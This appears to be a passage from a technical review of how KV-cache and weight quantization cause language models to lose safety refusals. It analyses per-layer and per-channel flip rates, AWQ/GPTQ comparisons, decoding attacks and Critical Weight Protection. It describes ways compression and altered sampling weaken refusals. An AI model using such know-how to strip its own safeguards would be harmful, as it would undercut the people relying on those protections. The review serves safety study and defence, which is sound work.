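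They first scanned the layers, rounding the cache of one layer at a time to 3 bits while keeping the others at 16 bits. For each layer, they counted flips, the requests that the original model refused and the compressed one answered. The critical layer is the one with the most flips. In Qwen2.5-7B, rounding layer 0 alone flipped 68.8% of refusals, and no other layer flipped more than 20.8%. In Yi-1.5-9B, 33 of 48 layers flipped more than 10% each. Such a scan could help decide how many bits to give each layer.

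At the critical layer, they calculated what they call Per-Channel Reduction (PCR):

PCR = 1 − (flip rate with a scale per channel / flip rate with one shared scale)

In Mistral-7B, the shared scale flipped 34.2% of refusals and separate scales flipped 7.9%, which gives a PCR of 1 − 7.9/34.2, or 77%.

To connect this number to the location of the signal, Xu and colleagues calculate the rounding error. Let R_c be the range of channel c, R the range of the widest channel, and b the number of bits. A shared scale has a step of R / (2^b − 1). If a value is equally likely to fall anywhere between two levels, its mean squared error is the squared step divided by 12:

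error with a shared scale = R² / (12 (2^b − 1)²)

error with its own scale = R_c² / (12 (2^b − 1)²)

Averaging over S, the set of channels that refusal depends on, and dividing one error by the other cancels everything except the ranges:

PCR for squared error = 1 − R_S² / R²

Here R_S² is the average of R_c² over the channels in S.

Suppose the widest channel has a range of 64 and the cache stores each value in 4 bits. The shared step is 64/15, or 4.27. With its own scale, a safety channel with a range of 2 would have a step of 0.133, and the formula gives 1 − 4/4,096, or 0.999. If the safety channel instead has a range of 57.6, its own step would be 3.84, only slightly finer than the shared step. The formula then gives 1 − 0.81, or 0.19.

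In the first case, if the channel's values lie between −1 and 1 and the grid has a level at zero, the shared scale makes them all round to zero, which destroys the signal completely. The formula assumes that values fall evenly between levels, which is false here, so it overstates the error, but the reduction is still about 0.996.

Xu and colleagues name both of these cases. In "outlier-crushes-safety" models, the refusal signal is in narrow channels that lose resolution because of the outliers, so PCR should be close to 1. In the opposite case, "outlier-as-safety", the safety channels are nearly as wide as the widest channel, and PCR should be close to 0.

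However, PCR could be fairly high even if the whole refusal signal were in outlier channels, because outliers differ in size. Suppose refusal depends on four channels, all of them outliers, with ranges of 64, 20, 20 and 20. The average squared range is 1,324, and the formula gives 1 − 1,324/4,096, or 0.68. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix and add that a low PCR also requires all the safety channels to have ranges close to the maximum.

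### What rounding separate groups of channels did

At the critical layer, Xu and colleagues also rounded only the outlier channels to 3 bits, then only the other channels. They defined outliers as the 5% of channels with the largest activations (about 10% in Mistral-Small-24B). Rounding only the other channels leaves the outliers at 16 bits, as LLM.int8() does, so it also tests whether this protection preserves refusals.

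The table gives the percentage of refusals that flipped, using a set of 63 prompts.

| Model | All channels, one scale | All channels, own scales | PCR | Outliers kept at 16 bits | Only outliers rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 14.7 | 8.8 | 40% | 17.6 | 5.9 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 23.5 | 11.8 | 50% | 8.8 | 17.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.8 | 31.2 | 55% | 50.0 | 31.2 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 19.6 | 8.7 | 56% | 8.7 | 8.7 |
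| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.6 | 5.9 | 70% | 5.9 | 3.9 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 8.3 | 2.1 | 75% | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 34.2 | 7.9 | 77% | 15.8 | 5.3 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 33.3 | 4.2 | 88% | 2.1 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.9 | 3.8 | 93% | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 5.4 | 0.0 | 100% | 1.8 | 0.0 |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 8.7 | 0.0 | 100% | 6.5 | 2.2 |

Their summary lists Mixtral at 88.9% instead of 40%, using a different set of prompts, so its lowest value is 50%. No model is close to zero with either figure. Xu and colleagues place the outlier-as-safety regime below 30%, so none of their models is a clear example of it. At most, the models with moderate values might have partial overlap.

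The last two columns are more informative about protection. Keeping the outliers at 16 bits reduced flips in ten of the eleven models and nearly eliminated flips in DeepSeek-7B and Qwen2.5-72B. But rounding only the outliers did little harm in those two models, so the outliers were damaging refusal mainly by stretching the rounding scale for other channels, as large weights can do in a weight matrix.

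Qwen2.5-7B is the best candidate for real overlap. Xu and colleagues repeated the channel tests for this model on AdvBench, where it had originally refused 515 requests. Rounding only the outlier channels flipped 16.1% of these refusals, and rounding a random 5% of channels flipped none. The outlier channels therefore matter disproportionately, but some of the difference arises because rounding a wide channel to 3 bits produces larger errors than rounding a narrow one.

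But protecting those same channels hardly helped. With the outliers at 16 bits and the rest at 3 bits, 75.1% of refusals still flipped, compared with 82.9% when everything was rounded. Qwen's outlier channels seem enriched for refusal, but most of what refusal depends on is outside them. In Mistral-7B, the only other model given this larger test, even the enrichment is doubtful, because rounding the outliers flipped 6.1% of refusals and rounding random channels flipped 3.0%, with overlapping margins of error.

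The PCR values are rough. Gemma-2-9B's perfect score comes from three flips among 56 refusals, all three of which disappeared. Yi-1.5-9B's score rose from 50% to 90% on 200 AdvBench requests. On the full AdvBench set, Qwen2.5-7B scored 74% and Mistral-7B 64%, which reverses their order in the table. When Xu and colleagues repeatedly drew 20 prompts (the number their protocol normally uses) from that set, the middle 90% of Mistral's estimates ranged from 0% to 100%.

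A moderate PCR also has explanations other than overlap. With 3 bits, a channel has only eight levels even when it has its own scale, and refusal might need more. Flips also don't rise in proportion to error, because a tiny disturbance can flip a request that the model only just refuses, while a firm refusal can survive a large one. PCR therefore measures how much a finer scale helps, and the location of the refusal signal has to be inferred from that.

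Xu and colleagues tried to connect the two more directly by measuring how far rounding pushed activations along the refusal direction. The push was 8.2 times as large in Qwen2.5-7B as in Mistral-7B (7.50 against 0.91). But Qwen's total rounding error was also 4.5 times as large, so the share along the refusal direction was less than twice as high. Absolute sizes are also hard to compare between these models. Bhandari and Wade found that activation vectors averaged 267 in length at a middle layer of Qwen2.5-7B and about 10 in a later version of the same Mistral model.

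### Lost refusals and perplexity

If refusal depends on a weak signal in narrow channels, rounding could damage it before general ability suffers. Xu and colleagues report that this happens. In their main example, Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals with a 4-bit cache, while its perplexity rose to only 1.03 times the original. The table compares flips on AdvBench with two other measures for seven of their models. For these results, they rounded every layer and gave each token its own scale.

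| Model | Bits | Perplexity | Refusal rate | Refusals flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4 | 5.22 → 5.37 | 63.1% → 61.9% | 15.2% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 3 | 5.30 → 6.66 | 91.9% → 74.6% | 20.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3 | 5.54 → 27.41 | 96.9% → 55.8% | 43.7% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 3 | 6.86 → 62.12 | 93.8% → 47.7% | 51.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | 6.43 → 30.96 | 93.1% → 96.3% | 1.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4 | 6.52 → 44,985 | 99.0% → 10.0% | 90.3% |
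| Gemma-2-9B | 2 | 7.73 → 2,589 | 99.0% → 8.1% | 91.8% |

Mistral stopped refusing 50 requests but started refusing about 44 that it had previously answered, so its overall refusal rate fell by only 1.2 points. Each lost refusal could still do harm, but this looks more like instability in borderline cases than a collapse of safety. Yi-1.5-9B is a better example of the effect, since its refusal rate fell by 17 points while its perplexity rose by about a quarter.

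In the most dramatic cases, the model broke down generally. With a 4-bit cache, Qwen2.5-7B's perplexity rose from 6.52 to 44,985, and its pass rate on a set of instruction-following tests fell from 69.5% to 16.6%. It also refused 97.2% of safe prompts, up from 4.8%, so it had lost the ability to tell safe prompts from harmful ones rather than becoming willing to help. Its lost refusals therefore aren't evidence of damage specific to safety, which matters for the question of overlap because Qwen2.5-7B is the main example of a model with a low PCR.

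Llama-3.1-8B seems to show the reverse, since its refusals stay intact while its perplexity rises nearly fivefold. The classifier that judges the responses may explain part of this, because it tends to label garbled text as a refusal. Xu and colleagues found 16 cases in which Llama answered a harmful request fluently when only the keys were rounded, but produced short, garbled output that the classifier counted as a refusal when the values were rounded too.

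To explain why refusal might fail before perplexity does, they use a ratio that compares the energy of the activations in the safety subspace (the few directions refusal depends on) with the average:

α = (energy per dimension in the safety subspace) / (energy per dimension overall)

Energy here means squared length. If rounding adds the same amount of noise in every dimension, the signal-to-noise ratio in the safety subspace is α times the overall ratio. With α = 0.01, the noise is a hundred times larger relative to the refusal signal than relative to the activations in general, so refusal could disappear while most of the vector stays nearly intact.

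The algebra is correct, but the conclusion depends on α being small. Xu and colleagues prove that a subspace with few dimensions doesn't guarantee this, because it can still hold a lot of energy. They choose values of α between 0.001 and 0.01 because these would explain the gap they observed between refusal and perplexity, so the gap can't also be evidence for those values. Yet in their abstract they present a hundredfold to thousandfold vulnerability as a finding.

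The argument also can't apply to every model. If the refusal signal were in outlier channels, its energy would normally be above average, so α would be greater than 1 and refusal should be more robust than perplexity.

### Restoring refusals

Xu and colleagues recovered many of the lost refusals in two ways. The first was to use finer scales, with one for every 64 channels. At 2 bits, this reduced the share of Gemma-2-9B's refusals that flipped from 91.8% to 2.7%, and at 3 bits it reduced DeepSeek-7B's from 51.6% to 7.6%, for about 3% more memory. It barely helped Qwen2.5-7B at 4 bits, where 88.2% of refusals still flipped.

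For Qwen, keeping the first two layers of the cache at 16 bits instead reduced flips from 90.3% to 1.9% and used 7% more memory. Protecting two layers chosen by how much attention they received left flips at 88.9%, so the benefit depended on which layers were protected. For Phi-3.5-mini, reducing flips from 43.8% to 6.9% required keeping the first 15 layers at 16 bits, which used 47% more memory.

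This is useful for anyone deploying these models, but Qwen's recovery is weak evidence about the role of outlier channels, because keeping a layer at 16 bits protects its ordinary channels too.

Results from other tests of finer scales are mixed. KIVI, an existing cache quantizer, gives each key channel its own scale and groups the value channels by 32. At 4 bits, it reduced Qwen2.5-7B's flips from 90.3% to 13.8%. A recovery that large is hard to explain if Qwen's refusal signal is mainly in its widest channels, because separate scales should do little for those. Xu and colleagues suggest that sixteen levels per channel are enough even for channels that overlap with outliers. At 2 bits, KIVI reduced Qwen's flips only from 80.2% to 62.1%. But it did no better for DeepSeek-7B, where flips fell from 85.3% to 66.4%, although that model has one of the highest PCR values.

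Xu and colleagues also tried rotating the keys and values, which mixes the channels and spreads an outlier's size over many of them. At 2 bits, rotation reduced Gemma's flips from 91.7% to zero and Mistral-7B's from 80.2% to 47.3%, but raised Qwen's from 80.2% to 92.4%. They took the increase as a sign that Qwen's refusal signal is in its outliers, where rotation would dilute it. But at 4 bits, rotation lowered Qwen's flips from 90.3% to 78.6%, which doesn't fit that explanation well.

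Their paper also gives two incompatible accounts of why a model with a low PCR would fail. In the method section, the model's safety channels are as wide as the outliers, so a shared scale represents them well and separate scales wouldn't help. In the discussion, the shared scale represents those same channels poorly. The first account follows from the formula but leaves the failure unexplained. The simplest explanation is that 3 or 4 bits are too few for such wide channels whatever the scale, in which case only more bits would help. The second account describes narrow channels, which should produce a high PCR.

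### From the cache back to the weights

Most of the damage in these experiments came from rounding the keys. Xu and colleagues rounded keys and values separately in nine models. In eight of them, rounding only the keys to 4 bits accounted for at least 76% of the flips. One of those eight had too few flips to compare, so its figure is a share of the rounding error instead. In Qwen2.5-7B, rounding the keys flipped 92.2% of refusals, while rounding the values flipped 0.6%.

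The results are harder to apply to protected weights because a key channel is an output of the key projection and so corresponds to a row of that matrix, whereas LLM.int8() and AWQ choose columns, based on the channels that enter the matrix. A model's refusal signal could therefore be concentrated in its widest key channels without being in the input channels that these methods protect, or the other way round.

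The errors also differ, because rounding a weight changes it once, whereas rounding the cache changes the activations themselves by an amount that depends on the other values sharing the scale. A comparable experiment on weights would round only the columns that multiply outlier channels, then only the remaining columns, and count the lost refusals each time. Rounding an equal number of random columns would serve as a control.

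## How refusal fares under methods that protect outliers

If refusal depended mainly on the weights a method protects, that method should preserve refusal at least as well as it preserves general quality. AWQ, which scales up salient channels before rounding, should then seldom produce a model that answers ordinary questions as well as before but refuses less often. Finding many such models would suggest that refusal relies on weights that AWQ rounds more coarsely. Finding few would be weaker evidence for dependence on the protected weights, because gentle rounding can leave refusal intact whichever weights it depends on.

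Early studies of how quantization affects safety had conflicting results. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) summarises three from 2024. Hong and colleagues found that quantization was generally safer than pruning, and that Llama 2 models rounded to 4 bits or more kept or improved their fairness scores. Kumar and colleagues reported that heavy rounding could make models more vulnerable, while moderate rounding might help them resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals). Belkhiter and colleagues found that AWQ and GPTQ could make models more resistant to attacks transferred from elsewhere but more susceptible to direct ones.

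### Refusal losses at stable quality

Kadadekar ran an experiment that comes close to testing the prediction. It covers 51 combinations of model and storage format, using six models. Forty use GGUF, a format for running models on personal computers, at up to seven levels of precision. The other eleven use AWQ or GPTQ, both at 4 bits. Unlike AWQ, GPTQ doesn't single out channels with large activations.

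Kadadekar calls a row "hidden-danger" if refusal falls by at least 10 percentage points while quality falls by no more than 2. The quality measure is BERTScore, which compares a model's answer with a reference answer. Nine rows meet this definition. Seven of them are among the eleven AWQ and GPTQ rows, and in those seven, refusal falls by 12 to 68 points.

Banterhearts' *Technical Report 142 v3* (2026), a longer account of the same data, gives the losses for each model. The table shows the change in refusal rate in percentage points, with refusals counted by phrase matching. The last column is Q4_K_M, a GGUF level of about 4.85 bits per weight that doesn't account for activations. The AWQ and GPTQ figures for Qwen2.5-7B are inferred from the averages for each format.

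| Model | AWQ | GPTQ | Q4_K_M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −61.8 | −68.2 | −3.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −24.5 | −47.7 | −4.1 |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | not available | −55.5 | −3.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −22.7 | −20.9 | −10.0 |
| Mistral-7B | −15.9 | −12.3 | −1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | about −14 | about −19 | +1.4 |

At face value, these results count against the prediction. AWQ protects the salient channels and Q4_K_M does not, yet every model kept more of its refusals under Q4_K_M.

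Phrase matching probably overstates some of the losses. The most common refusal from Llama-3.2-1B changed from "I can't assist with" to "I can't provide instructions" under AWQ and "I can't fulfill that" under GPTQ, and a fixed list of phrases may miss new wording. When a judge model scored the responses, the losses for Llama-3.2-1B were 37.4 points under AWQ and 44.3 under GPTQ. For Llama-3.2-3B, the judge and the phrase list gave nearly the same results. The Mistral-7B figures in the table mean little because, even at baseline, the phrase list misses most of the refusals that the judge detects. The losses in both GGUF hidden-danger rows were also smaller when scored by the judge, at 3.6 points, well below the 10-point threshold.

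Refusal changed much more under AWQ and GPTQ than under Q4_K_M by both measures. The largest change in refusal according to the judge was 56.8 points for AWQ, 51.4 for GPTQ and 2.7 for Q4_K_M. The largest losses by phrase matching were 61.8, 68.2 and 10.0 points, respectively. Comparing AWQ's phrase-matching losses with the judge's 2.7 points for Q4_K_M would be misleading because it mixes the two measures.

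A more serious problem is that the GGUF models, including the baselines, ran in Ollama, while the AWQ and GPTQ models ran in Hugging Face's Transformers library. Any difference in results caused by the software is therefore counted as an effect of AWQ or GPTQ. The two 7-billion-weight models were also compared with 8-bit baselines, because Ollama had no 16-bit versions of them.

The quality scores suggest that something besides rounding changed. Under AWQ, Llama-3.2-1B's BERTScore rose by 8.3 points, and its ROUGE-L score, which measures overlap in wording with a reference answer, rose by 25.8 points. Rounding is unlikely to improve a model that much. Banterhearts' *Technical Report 125 v3* describes the Llama scores as inflated, and its companion report suggests that the quantized models wrote longer and more structured answers. If the prompt format or other settings differed between the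 programs, that could have changed both the answers and the refusals. Running the unrounded models in Transformers would separate the effects of these differences from those of rounding.

Comparing AWQ with GPTQ avoids most of this problem, since both were run in the same software, at 4 bits and against the same baselines. Refusals fell less with AWQ than with GPTQ in three of the five models they share, and more in the other two. The average drop was 27.8 points with AWQ and about 33.5 with GPTQ, but without Qwen2.5-1.5B the averages are about 29 and 30. In these models, protecting salient channels seems to have done little to preserve refusal.

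### Five methods in three languages

Al Hakim and colleagues found much smaller losses in English. They tested the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with five quantization methods. AWQ and GPTQ rounded the weights to 4 bits, while the other three rounded both weights and activations to 8 bits. LLM.int8() keeps outlier channels at 16 bits, SmoothQuant rescales channels to make activations easier to round, and FP8 uses a floating-point grid without setting any channels aside.

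The table shows the average change, in percentage points, in the share of safe responses to MultiJail, a set of harmful instructions in several languages. A judge model labelled the responses. The SmoothQuant averages leave out Gemma, which produced only invalid or irrelevant answers after quantization.

| Method | English | Korean | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWQ (4-bit) | −0.4 | −4.1 | −4.1 |
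| GPTQ (4-bit) | −1.4 | −7.4 | −9.0 |
| SmoothQuant (8-bit) | +0.1 | −1.4 | −3.5 |
| FP8 (8-bit) | −0.6 | −1.1 | −1.1 |
| LLM.int8() (8-bit) | +0.4 | −0.8 | −0.5 |

AWQ's largest English loss on this test was 2.6 points, in Llama. On two other sets of harmful English requests, attack success rates for the AWQ-quantized models also stayed within 2.6 points of the original models' rates.

The losses in Korean and Arabic were larger, so testing only in English would have missed most of the damage. Some were also large relative to the model's original performance. Llama gave safe responses to only 15.2% of the Korean instructions at full precision and to 9.6% after AWQ, a loss of more than a third. Some of the lost responses may have become nonsense rather than harmful answers, because the judge labeled unrelated or unintelligible text separately.

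Refusal under LLM.int8(), which keeps outlier channels at 16 bits, stayed close to its full-precision level in all three languages. This is consistent with refusal depending on those channels, but FP8 did almost as well without keeping any channels at 16 bits. The simpler explanation is that 8 bits are enough to preserve refusal in these models.

AWQ and GPTQ make a better comparison because they use the same number of bits. In Korean and Arabic, AWQ lost about half as many safe responses as GPTQ. Part of the difference comes from Llama, which GPTQ seems to have damaged in general. Llama's accuracy on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test about safety, fell from 76.5% to 34.7% under GPTQ but only to 75.9% under AWQ.

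Qwen is more informative because GPTQ reduced its SafetyBench accuracy by only 2.3 points. Under GPTQ, its share of safe responses fell by 6.8 points in Korean and 9.1 in Arabic, compared with 1.1 and 3.8 under AWQ. This is some evidence that AWQ's protection helps safety beyond preserving general ability, although SafetyBench was in English and Qwen's general ability in Korean and Arabic may have fallen more.

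### Leaving salient channels unrounded

AWQ still rounds the channels it protects, whereas QUIK, another 4-bit method, leaves some salient vectors unrounded, so it tests the prediction more directly. *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025) compared QUIK with AWQ and with QuIP#, which smooths the weights with a mathematical transform instead of protecting a salient set.

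The experiment used instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B and 1,067 questions, chosen because GPT-4o rated them likely to be refused. A judge model classified each answer as safe or unsafe based on whether it was harmless, not whether it was a refusal. The table compares the change in the share of safe answers with the change in accuracy on factual questions, both in percentage points.

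| Method | Llama, safe | Llama, factual | Mistral, safe | Mistral, factual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QUIK | +0.2 | −2.9 | −8.4 | −19.9 |
| AWQ | −3.6 | −1.2 | −1.7 | −1.0 |
| QuIP# | −8.6 | −1.8 | −5.3 | −2.0 |

Quantizing Llama with QUIK barely changed its safety, according to both the judge model and five linguists who rated the answers. The linguists found 90.6% of Llama's answers safe before quantization and 90.8% after. Kharinaev and colleagues suggest that the salient weights QUIK leaves unrounded may carry some of Llama's safety-related abilities.

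In Mistral, however, QUIK was the least safe of the three methods. Kharinaev and colleagues describe this Mistral model as unaligned, so it may have had less trained refusal to preserve. But factual accuracy fell further than safety, so QUIK probably damaged the model generally.

In both models, QUIK preserved safe answers better than factual accuracy, while AWQ and QuIP# did the reverse. This is the best support these comparisons give for the prediction, but it is limited because there are only two models and a point of safety isn't equivalent to a point of factual accuracy. QUIK and QuIP# also differ in many ways besides their treatment of salient weights. Running QUIK with random vectors left unrounded would show whether the choice of vectors matters.

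The same study also shows why SafetyBench is a poor measure of refusal. Kharinaev and colleagues included a version of Llama with the refusal direction removed. Human raters found 37.0% of its answers unsafe, compared with 7.4% for the original, yet both versions scored 73.9% on SafetyBench.

### AWQ under altered sampling

*Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama-2-7B-chat, quantized to 4 bits with AWQ, complied with 42.4% of harmful requests under a decoding attack, which changes how the model samples its next token to make it more likely to comply. Because of the attack, this figure isn't comparable to the 0.3% baseline in the paper's table of unquantized models.

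With the same altered sampling, the unquantized model complied with 25.1% of requests, so AWQ added 17.3 points instead of 42.1. Averaged over the six sampling settings tested, AWQ added 11.8 points. For Gemma-7B-Instruct, it added 6.2. These are still substantial losses of refusal, and the models' scores for general helpfulness hardly changed.

However, 8-bit AWQ raised attack success rates almost as much as 4-bit AWQ in this test, by 10.0 points for Llama and 6.0 for Gemma. If rounding errors were the cause, the 8-bit increases should have been far smaller, so something else in the set-up may have raised the rates. In a separate comparison of bit widths for Llama, the attack success rate under AWQ rose from 10.5% at 8 bits to 17.4% at 4 and 38.6% at 2, which looks more like damage from rounding.

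Chen and colleagues also tested three methods that train the model on sample text as part of quantization. 4-bit versions of Llama complied with 17% to 42% of harmful requests when the sample was ten ordinary conversations, and with 71% to 85% when it was ten harmful examples. For methods that include training, the choice of text can therefore weaken refusal more than the rounding does. This doesn't apply to AWQ, which involves no training.

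### Why the comparisons disagree

Two of these studies tested Qwen2.5-7B under AWQ and got very different results. Its refusal rate fell by about 14 points in Kadadekar's test, while its share of safe English responses rose by 0.6 in the study by Al Hakim and colleagues. Bit width and model size can't explain the difference. The studies used different prompts and scoring, and Kadadekar's baseline ran in different software.

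Model size may still explain part of the wider disagreement. In Kadadekar's data, AWQ reduced refusal by an average of 36 points in the three models with up to 3.2 billion weights, and by about 15 points in the two with 7 billion. Al Hakim and colleagues tested only models with 7 to 8 billion weights. But the models also differ in training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

Calibration data could also make AWQ look like a worse test of dependence than it is. According to Banterhearts, none of the formats in Kadadekar's test used safety-related prompts for calibration, so AWQ may have given little protection to channels that are salient mainly for harmful requests.

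AWQ shrinks the errors in salient weights but doesn't eliminate them, so refusal might depend entirely on those weights and still degrade because it needs more precision than AWQ gives them. But general ability also depends heavily on the same weights, and it mostly survives. This explanation therefore works only if refusal tolerates less error than other abilities do.

LLM.int8() and QUIK avoid this problem by leaving the protected values unrounded. Both did well on safety in some tests, but LLM.int8() also stores every other weight in 8 bits, and QUIK did badly on Mistral. Neither result isolates the effect of protecting outliers.

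### What changed inside the models

Kadadekar also looked for internal changes that could explain the lost refusals (Banterhearts, *Technical Report 146*, 2026). Kadadekar ran prompts through the eleven AWQ and GPTQ models and the six unquantized originals, recording activations and next-token probabilities without generating any answers.

The results did not consistently support the idea that quantization makes a model less certain how to begin its answer to a harmful request. The researchers measured this uncertainty by entropy, which is higher when the probabilities are spread over more tokens. AWQ raised entropy in four of five models, while GPTQ lowered it in five of six. In Llama-3.2-1B, entropy rose slightly under AWQ and fell sharply under GPTQ, although the refusal rate, measured by phrase matching, fell by more than 60 points under both. Measures of the model's confidence were no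 better at identifying the dangerous rows.

The refusal direction barely changed in all eleven quantized models, with a cosine similarity to the original between 0.980 and 0.999. This extends Chhabra and Khalili's finding from 8-bit models to 4-bit ones. Banterhearts reports that the direction's length changed by at most 2.3%, which doesn't support its suggestion that the direction survives but becomes too weak to cause refusal.

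Cosine similarity can stay high even when quantization loses part of the signal, because a few large channels can dominate it. If outlier channels accounted for 96% of the direction's squared length and rounding erased the direction in all the remaining channels, the similarity would still be √0.96, or about 0.98. The direction is also a difference between averages over 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, so errors that vary from prompt to prompt mostly cancel. Those errors could still push individual requests from refusal to compliance.

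The test most relevant to outliers examined what Kadadekar calls safety-associated neurons, which are channels in the token's vector, not the MLP neurons of the ablation studies. In each of five layers, the researchers took the 5% of channels whose average activation differed most between harmful and harmless prompts. They measured how far quantization moved the activations in those channels and in the rest.

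The safety-associated channels had 1.39 times as much error on average, with ratios ranging from 1.19 to 1.55 across the eleven models. Banterhearts interprets this as disproportionate damage to the parts of the model that matter for safety.

A simpler explanation is that these channels have larger activations. Suppose one channel averages 12 on harmful prompts and 10 on harmless ones, while another averages 1.2 and 1.0. The differences are 2 and 0.2, so the selection rule favours the first channel. If quantization moves every activation by 5%, the error in the first channel is also ten times as large, although the relative error is the same in both.

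The researchers compared absolute errors without adjusting for the size of the activations. If errors grow in proportion to activations, the selected channels' activations would need to be only about 1.39 times as large as the others' to produce the whole effect. Dividing each channel's error by its normal variation, or comparing the selected channels with others of similar size, would correct for this. The number of selected channels that are outlier channels would measure the overlap directly, but neither the paper nor the technical report gives it.

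The size of the error doesn't track the loss of refusal very well either. At the deepest layer tested in Llama-3.2-1B, the average error in the safety-associated channels was 0.120 under AWQ and 0.218 under GPTQ, yet the model lost almost as many refusals under AWQ as under GPTQ.

Kadadekar found that the error ratio didn't distinguish dangerous rows from "neutral" ones, but the test had no group of AWQ or GPTQ models that had clearly kept their refusals. A row was called neutral if it simply failed to meet the definition of hidden danger, which requires stable quality. The reported averages (1.34 for dangerous rows and 1.50 for neutral ones) match a comparison of the seven hidden-danger rows with the four Qwen rows. Kadadekar's paper describes the two Qwen2.5-1.5B rows as failures of both quality and safety, and all four Qwen rows lost at least 14 points of refusal as measured by phrase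 matching.

How badly the neutral rows failed depends on the measure. A model card hosted by FriendliAI gives the AWQ version of Qwen2.5-1.5B a refusal rate of 91.0% on AdvBench, as rated by Kadadekar's main judge model. The model may therefore be safer than the phrase count suggests, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

The statistics have the same problem. The reported p-value of 0.98 matches a one-sided test of whether the dangerous rows had higher error ratios than the Qwen rows. Testing whether they had lower ratios gives 0.036. That doesn't mean that less error makes a model more dangerous, because the test compares Qwen with the other model families.

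Banterhearts got the same p-value, 0.036, when it tested whether dangerous rows had shorter refusal directions, and it treats this as a sign that weak directions make a model vulnerable. But that test also compares Qwen with the other models. Bhandari and Wade found that activations were much larger overall in Qwen2.5-7B than in Mistral. Qwen's activations can therefore be large enough that a longer refusal direction needn't be a stronger signal relative to the rest of the vector.

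Because the internal measures failed, Kadadekar proposes screening quantized models by how the wording of their refusals changes. The screening score combines four features, including the share of refusals that begin with the most common opening and the average refusal length. It flagged all nine hidden-danger rows and one borderline row, and rated 23 of the 45 quantized rows as low risk. But Kadadekar chose the features and thresholds using the same data. The score also flagged every AWQ and GPTQ row, so it may partly be detecting the switch from Ollama to Transformers.

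## What happens when weights are protected for the sake of safety

Most of the evidence so far is correlational. Kadadekar, for example, found larger errors in safety-associated channels but does not claim that they cause the lost refusals. Choosing which weights to protect by a safety score, by contrast, is an intervention. If it preserves refusals that are lost under an ordinary protected set of the same size, the two sets differ in a way that affects refusal.

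This inference requires three conditions. Ordinary quantization must weaken refusal, since otherwise there is no loss for protection to prevent. Protecting an equally large random set of weights must preserve refusal less well. The protected model must also still answer harmless requests.

### Critical Weight Protection

The most direct attempt is Critical Weight Protection, which Al Hakim and colleagues adapted from a method for making skin-disease classifiers fairer. They run 128 examples from AdvBench through the model and compute each weight's Fisher score (its average squared gradient) for predicting the target answers. This is the safety term, I_safe. They get a second score, I_gen, from 128 ordinary instructions in a set called Dolly. The safety score is the difference:

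safety score = I_safe − β · I_gen

The factor β, which was 1 in the main tests, sets how much a weight's general importance lowers its safety score. Al Hakim and colleagues compute a similar score for fairness from stereotyped sentences and Wikipedia text. They add the two scores, so safety alone doesn't determine which weights are protected. The top 60% of weights stay at 16 bits, and AWQ rounds the rest to 4 bits.

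Some invented numbers show what the subtraction does when β is 1:

| Weight | I_safe | I_gen | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | 7 |
| B | 40 | 38 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 5 | 30 | −25 |

Weight A ranks first, although safety is most sensitive to weight B. The method also protects weight C, which matters for nothing, before weight D, which safety needs. Like the set difference in the ablation studies, the score is meant to find weights specific to safety, not all the weights that safety depends on.

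The ranking also depends on which answers the model had to predict, which Al Hakim and colleagues don't specify. AdvBench supplies the opening of a compliant answer for each harmful instruction, whereas Wei and colleagues used the model's own refusals. A model trained to refuse assigns a very low probability to a compliant opening, so that opening would probably produce larger gradients than a refusal. If the gradients were three times as large, I_safe would be nine times as large, and subtracting I_gen would change the ranking much less. That might be why β made little difference. When Al Hakim and colleagues varied β from 0.5 to 1.5 and kept between 20% and 60% of the weights, attack success on one test stayed between 4.3% and 5.6%.

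### Safer than the original model

The table gives the percentage of safe responses to MultiJail, the multilingual set of harmful instructions, with 60% of the weights protected.

| Model | Language | Original | AWQ | AWQ with protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | English | 92.9 | 93.7 | 92.5 |
| Gemma-7B | Korean | 50.9 | 45.3 | 54.5 |
| Gemma-7B | Arabic | 57.1 | 56.0 | 62.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | English | 83.3 | 80.6 | 90.3 |
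| Llama-3.1-8B | Korean | 15.2 | 9.6 | 66.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Arabic | 31.9 | 24.7 | 89.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | English | 87.1 | 87.7 | 88.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Korean | 81.3 | 80.2 | 90.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Arabic | 81.4 | 77.6 | 89.1 |

In Korean and Arabic, where AWQ had reduced safety, protection fully restored it in all three models. At first sight, this is what you would expect if AWQ had been rounding the weights that refusal depends on.

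But the recovery is larger than protection can explain. Protection keeps a weight at its original value, so at most it should return the model to its original behaviour. Llama's safe responses in Korean rose from 15.2% to 66.1%, and they rose above the original level in every Korean and Arabic test.

The judge labelled only 26.3% of the original Llama's Korean responses unsafe and 58.1% invalid, meaning unnatural or irrelevant. The protected model's responses were 66.1% safe, so at most 33.9% were invalid, a drop of at least 24 points. The same calculation gives a drop of at least 35 points in Arabic. The protected model evidently produced intelligible answers more often in these languages, which is hard to attribute to rounding 40% of its weights. A difference in the prompt format or in how the model generated its answers might explain the improvement, but Al Hakim and colleagues don't discuss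 the cause.

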